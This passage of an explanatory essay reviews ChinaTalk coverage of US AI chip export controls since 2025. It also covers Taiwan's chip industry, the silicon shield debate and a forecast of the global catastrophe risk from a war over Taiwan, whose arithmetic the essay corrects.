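- Companies that wanted to go beyond the cap had to become "verified end users". They would account for their chips twice a year, accept inspections and protect the models they stored.

A big American cloud company such as Microsoft could get a single approval covering every country in the middle group. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, with no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

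Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, explained why the controls reached so far beyond China. He said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, cited reports that smugglers had built a data centre purely to show Nvidia's inspectors and shipped the chips out after the visit.

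Patel expected the rule to reduce Nvidia's sales, because the West didn't have enough data centres to take the chips that other countries couldn't buy. Schneider asked whether Donald Trump, who was about to take office, would keep it. Goodrich doubted that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap, since they couldn't even meet orders from Baidu and Tencent. Heim agreed that they wouldn't for now. His database of about 700 AI systems had hardware details for 260, and he had found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. But he thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed that Chinese suppliers would remain unable to fill the gap.

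The third episode, "MORE Export Controls: Foundry, DRAM, and Reflections on Biden", was posted on 16 January. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Heim had described the problem with foundries ten days earlier. TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had probably made its main processor, although Huawei was on a US blacklist and the chip was too powerful to sell to any Chinese buyer. Heim thought TSMC's engineers should have noticed, because the chip was far larger than a smartphone processor.

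The new rule put the burden of proof on the foundries. BIS would presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer confirmed that it fell below the performance limits or a trusted packaging company vouched for it, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected most phone and PC processors to avoid the restrictions because they have fewer than 30 billion transistors. It estimated in *US Export Control Updates Announced on January 16th* (2025) that the rule would cost TSMC 1% to 3% of revenue, and noted that the changes also covered certain kinds of DRAM.

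### The rules since then

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so nobody found out whether Patel was right about Nvidia. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and promised something "much simpler", according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

US policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction more than once. The diffusion rule did not restrict Nvidia's H20, and Heim said in January 2025 that the controls needed to cover it. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Wang thought Nvidia was unlikely to get one, but by August the administration was allowing sales in return for a 15% fee, the subject of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse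 them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under the terms in the Federal Register, a chipmaker can ship to China and Macau at most half as much of each product as it ships to American users, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also collects 25% on each sale, according to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*.

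Chinese companies can rent chips over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Heim said in January 2025 that the diffusion rule didn't cover this. On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round US export controls, and it took effect four days later (BIS 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally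 repeals most of the diffusion rule and makes it harder for chip designers without BIS approval to get past the foundry rule. The administration has therefore dropped its predecessor's system of national caps but shares its concern about South-East Asia. In early December it was too soon to tell how much Chinese use of foreign data centres the rule would stop.

### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to how few good chips China makes. Goodrich knew of no large data centre outside China that ran on Chinese AI chips. In the ChinaTalk episode *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, subtitled "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia", Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, discussed signs that the controls were working. Admissions from China are harder to dismiss than the views of a former Biden official, who might be expected to think so.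 A Huawei representative told *Caijing* in September 2024 that Ascend chips depended on South Korean HBM, and Wu's article adds that China had no effective and reliable substitute. ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate that China has about an eighth of the world's AI compute is consistent with this evidence, though Chinese companies' cautious spending may partly explain the low share.

Critics object that the controls cost American companies sales and push China to replace their products. Nvidia did have substantial sales to lose. It took in $6.16 billion from China in the first half of 2024, 42% more than a year earlier, and Wang calculated that it was on pace to ship 1.4 million H20s in 2025 before the government stepped in. There is also good evidence that China is replacing American products. China Mobile, a state telecoms operator, asked for bids on more than 9,200 Huawei AI servers. Rhodium Group's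 *Slaying Self-Reliance* finds that American controls led Chinese companies to stockpile foreign tools and sped up the work of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry. An expert whom Zhang interviewed expected more Chinese developers to try domestic chips because Nvidia's were expensive and hard to get.

But China was trying to replace foreign chips before the US restricted AI chips in 2022. CXMT, for example, was founded in about 2016. The controls have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and CXMT, while making it harder for both to produce good chips. American toolmakers pulled their maintenance staff out of CXMT, and Wang thinks the company will eventually need the lithography machines it can't buy. This evidence suggests the critics are right that the controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but the controls still seem to be limiting how many good ones China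 can make.

Goodrich said in January 2025 that the US would have to take a hard look at its rules if China could produce millions of comparable AI chips with comparable memory. Nearly two years later, CXMT was still working to mass-produce HBM3, a generation of memory that SK Hynix had been selling since 2022.

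## Taiwan, TSMC and the risk of war

Most of the advanced AI chips that the US tries to keep out of China come from Taiwan. Lin Hong-wen, a journalist who has covered the industry since 1993, estimates that TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced processors. ChinaTalk published its Mandarin interview with him, *中文版:打造矽盾*, on 11 October 2024 and an English transcript, *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*, a week later. Arrian Ebrahimi, who writes the newsletter *Chip Capitols*, hosted, and Ottinger and Welch co-hosted.

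### How Taiwan built TSMC

Lin doesn't think Taiwan's planners foresaw any of this. In the 1950s the island made textiles, umbrellas and Christmas lights. The important steps came later, when the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government body, licensed chip technology from RCA, an American company that was preparing to leave the business. Taiwan sent 40 to 50 people to RCA for training. They then set up a production line at ITRI that could make chips in commercial quantities, which few research institutes would have attempted. TSMC and its local rival UMC both grew out of ITRI, then expanded in a government science park at Hsinchu, where companies could deal with the state through a single office.

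According to Ebrahimi, TSMC founder Morris Chang complained that Miller's *Chip War* gave the government too much credit. Lin's history mostly supports Miller, at least on the early years, since TSMC's first engineers and technology came through ITRI.

One of Ottinger's two questions was which policies since Taiwan's land reform had mattered most to TSMC. She noted that the reform, which followed the Nationalists' arrival, had raised farm output and let later generations go to school. Lin cited talent, capital and technology, and added that Taiwan's computer makers had given local chip companies a market. He only partly answered her question, since these are conditions more than policies.

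Her other question was about TBMC, a state-backed company that hopes to manufacture drugs for other firms as TSMC manufactures chips. Lin doubted that TSMC's model would work for drugs. A biotech drug takes about 30 steps to make and a chip about 1,500, and a new chip factory costs at least $10 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of many drug factories. Competitors can therefore enter the drug business far more easily. Manufacturing is also such a small part of a drug's price that a more efficient factory saves the customer little.

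TSMC started three or four generations behind the leaders. Lin dates the first signs of a lead to about 2000, and says TSMC pulled ahead only after Chang returned as chief executive in 2009 and spent heavily on a new generation of chips. Chang moved his possible successors between research, sales and factory management, partly to see how they coped under pressure. Lin ranks customer service above technology. Unlike TSMC, Intel and Samsung sell their own products, so they have a reason to keep their best manufacturing for themselves. C. C. Wei, who now runs TSMC, reportedly gets to work at 4:30 a.m. to talk to customers in Europe and America.

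### The silicon shield

Welch asked whether ordinary Taiwanese people use the term "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's central role in chipmaking deters an attack on it. Lin said that foreign media had invented the term. Taiwanese people call TSMC the "nation-guarding sacred mountain", though he thought most of them understood the idea of a silicon shield. Apple, Nvidia and the makers of missiles and fighter jets all need chips from Taiwan, so a war there would hurt distant countries, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

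Ebrahimi, who had spent a summer in Taiwan, suggested that people there follow foreign news mainly for its effect on the island, while Americans think about the whole world order. Lin largely agreed and said the difference came from each country's position. The United States is at the centre of world affairs, while Taiwan can't join the United Nations, competes at the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei" and has had to concentrate on survival. He compared the Taiwanese to stagehands dressed in black, who had moved the props for Apple and Nvidia until the audience suddenly noticed them. These are only two people's impressions, but they help explain why Lin talks about chips as a way for Taiwan to be useful and understood. He welcomed TSMC's new factories abroad for the same reason, despite their much higher costs.

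Five months later, many Taiwanese were much less pleased about those factories. On 28 February 2025, Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance argued on camera with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, at the White House. Within days Trump, who had accused Taiwan during the election campaign of taking American jobs, announced that TSMC would invest $100 billion in the United States. In *As Washington changes course on Ukraine, Taiwan wonders about its own fate*, Valentine (2025) spoke to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, who believed Trump was trying to gain leverage over Taiwan.

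Ottinger and Zhang collected Taiwanese reactions in ChinaTalk's *Taiwan on Trump-Zelenskyy, Getting Nukes, TSMC Deal*, posted on 5 March. Many come from PTT, a forum a bit like Reddit where users "push" or "boo" each comment. Ottinger and Zhang say they favoured recurring themes and arguments in which both sides were getting pushes, and they warn that there was no broad consensus. PTT also doesn't display vote totals. The post is therefore useful for seeing which arguments were circulating that week, but it gives little indication of how many people believed them.

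The longer pieces in the round-up disagree about what Taiwan should do:

- Gu Shu-ren, an editor at *CommonWealth Magazine*, argued that the US had supported Taiwan when the island was strategically useful, as in the Korean War, and dropped it when it wasn't, as in the 1970s. Taiwan should therefore keep America dependent on its chips, and avoid a war at all costs because Trump dislikes them.
- The reporter Jiang Liangcheng thought that President Lai Ching-te should talk to Trump about money instead of geopolitics.
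- Meihua News Network, a pro-China outlet, wanted Taiwan to reopen talks with Beijing because the US was unreliable.
- James Hsieh, a political influencer, wanted Taiwan to back the US firmly and stop criticising Trump over Ukraine.

Some people also wanted Taiwan to have nuclear weapons. It was about two years from having one when the US made it stop in 1988, and Mr. Shen, a YouTuber with more than 700,000 subscribers, thought it was time to start again. A PTT user responded to this kind of regret about the program's end by saying that if the Chiang family had got nuclear weapons, it might still be ruling Taiwan as a dictatorship.

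Angela Oung chose eleven Facebook comments on the TSMC deal for the round-up, and none of them supports it. One renames the company "ASMC", for American. Another compares Wei to a hostage. A third accuses the government of giving away "the silicon shield we spent decades building", and a fourth blames both main parties, saying the Kuomintang (KMT) built TSMC and the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) sold it. Eleven comments picked by one person are weak evidence of public opinion, but the fear they express does follow from Gu's argument. If America protects Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese factories, each factory in Arizona slightly reduces its reason to do so.

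In July 2026 TSMC pledged a further $100 billion for Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). Stimson reported in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) that Wei announced another $100 billion on 4 December, for a potential total of $365 billion. The formal statements from TSMC and the US government still gave the total as $265 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026).

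Pledges to make chips in the United States take years to fulfil. When Lin launched the English edition of his book in October 2025, he said it would be "difficult within 10 years" for Taiwanese companies to make half of America's chips there, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump wrong to have Taiwan chip on his shoulder* (2025). He said the main obstacles were talent and culture. So the shield, if there is one, probably isn't moving to Arizona very quickly.

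Schneider wrote "I don't buy Silicon Shield" in the notes to an August 2025 podcast episode. ChinaTalk published the transcript, *Launching our Defense Podcast!*, on 30 September under his name and Eleanor Randolph's. Ottinger isn't listed and doesn't speak in it.

Schneider accepts that the cost of a war might persuade Japan or the Philippines to take Taiwan's defence more seriously. But he argues that trade has failed to prevent wars since ancient Greece, and that a strong military that the enemy expects you to use is a far better deterrent. China could also invade or blockade Taiwan but still allow chip exports, in which case he suspects America wouldn't care. Tony Stark, one of his co-hosts, used to work in Congress, where he and others tried to make Wall Street understand what a war would cost. Investors responded by protecting their own money and did nothing to improve deterrence.

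The co-hosts disagree about how replaceable TSMC is. Eric Robinson thinks other countries can copy what Taiwan does. Stark estimates that replacing TSMC would take ten years and perhaps half a trillion dollars. Stark's estimate fits Lin's account better, but it doesn't save the shield argument, because a nearly irreplaceable factory can still fail to deter a government that wants the island for other reasons. Schneider's point about letting the chips out seems the hardest to answer, although it assumes that the factories would keep working through a blockade or an invasion.

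### A forecast of the damage

Joel McGuire trusts soldiers and weapons more than chips to protect Taiwan. *Formosa*, his study with Ottinger, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. He did the analysis and writing, and she edited it. The study dates from about June 2025, since readers' comments discuss the American bombing of Iran that month. McGuire forecasts conflicts as a hobby and once came fourth out of 3,909 in a competition to predict the war in Ukraine. He claims no expertise on Taiwan and spent about 40 hours on the project.

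McGuire estimates that the possibility of an invasion of Taiwan adds about 1.5 percentage points to the risk, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points of this. He calculates that share by multiplying a 37% chance of an invasion within ten years by a 50% chance that the US intervenes and a 5% chance that the war then turns nuclear. The 37% comes from a group of forecasters, and his own estimate is 25%.

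The 5% is his own guess and mostly covers accidents. For example, the US might bomb China's anti-ship missiles and accidentally destroy some nuclear ones. China would put its remaining nuclear forces on alert, and the US might mistake this for preparation to strike first. He doesn't go higher because earlier conflicts involving nuclear powers, such as the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, stayed conventional.

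The other 0.6 points come from AI and biological risks, which McGuire thinks would grow because the US and China would stop working together to reduce them. He starts from a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 (7% from AI and 3% from biology), then narrows it down. The starting figures are average estimates from subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

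| Assumption | Percentage points left |
|---|---|
| Combined AI and biological risk by 2100 | 10 |
| People could remove 40% of that risk | 4 |
| 75% of the removable part needs international coordination | 3 |
| 65% of that depends on the US and China | 1.95 |
| An invasion would destroy 33% of their cooperation | 0.64 |

The last assumption represents 25 years without coordination out of the 75 remaining until 2100. McGuire says he is making up numbers to show how such a forecast would work.

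The experts put the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. By McGuire's estimate, Taiwan accounts for 1.5 percentage points of that risk, which is about 8% of the experts' total and about 17% of the superforecasters'.

But the 1.5 is the sum of a figure that already allows for the 63% chance that China doesn't invade (0.9) and one that assumes it does (0.6). On McGuire's inputs, an actual invasion would add about 3.1 points (2.5 nuclear and 0.6 from the rest). Allowing for the chance that China doesn't invade, the added risk is about 1.2 points, which is 6% of the experts' total or 13% of the superforecasters'. His conclusion that Taiwan is a large part of the risk still holds after this correction, if one accepts the guesses.

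McGuire wants Taiwan to reassure Beijing that it won't declare independence, and to use cheap weapons such as drones and mines to make itself harder to conquer. He calculates that even doubling Taiwan's defence budget, for $17 billion a year, would save lives at about $2,600 each, compared with $5,000 for the best global health charities. The calculation assumes that the extra money would halve the chance of invasion, which is a guess. It also counts only one year of spending, although the danger he describes lasts ten years. Over ten years, the spending would cost about $26,000 per life saved, more than the charities.

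One reader, whom McGuire addresses as Joseph, argued that effective altruists shouldn't openly support arming Taiwan. Joseph thought this could hurt the movement's few members in China and make it harder to work with Chinese groups that care about AI safety. McGuire agreed that the risk was real and said any such campaign should probably avoid the movement's name. He thought the decision to run one should depend on its harms and benefits. The objection is serious under his own model, in which lost cooperation on AI and biology accounts for about 40% of the harm he wants to prevent. Joseph also feared that a build-up might prompt China to attack sooner. McGuire thought Taiwan could lower that risk by choosing deadlier weapons instead of building a visibly larger force.

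Other readers had a more basic complaint, that the estimate leaves out chips. An invasion that destroyed TSMC's factories could slow AI by a couple of years, which might allow more time to make it safe. It could also make the AI race closer by leaving China with a larger share of the rebuilt chip industry. Nobody in the discussion could say which effect would be bigger, but two readers thought chips mattered more than anything McGuire had counted. He had mentioned the idea only in a footnote. When another reader asked whether trade and TSMC might deter China, he answered that Xi seemed less sensitive to economic pressure than earlier leaders, which puts him close to Schneider on the silicon shield.

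### More than a flashpoint

In "Goodbye, Taiwan", the diary she wrote as she left in March 2026, Ottinger complains that her friends in America always turn the conversation to invasion dates and Chinese aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence zone. She objects to treating the island as "a chess piece", and finds it tragic when people who don't live there reduce her life to "ominous news headlines".

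She makes the case through small scenes from ordinary life and doesn't discuss military risk. In one, she asks her husband's grandfather, a farmer, what he and his wife do for fun in the countryside, and he answers, "We love to go out and vote!" A reader who knows Taiwan only from percentage estimates like McGuire's would learn from this what an invasion would destroy.

Her complaint is about proportion and doesn't contradict the forecast she edited, but it applies to ChinaTalk too. Judging by their titles, about half of the twelve latest posts on its Taiwan page that spring were about war, deterrence or the Chinese military, including one with her name on it.
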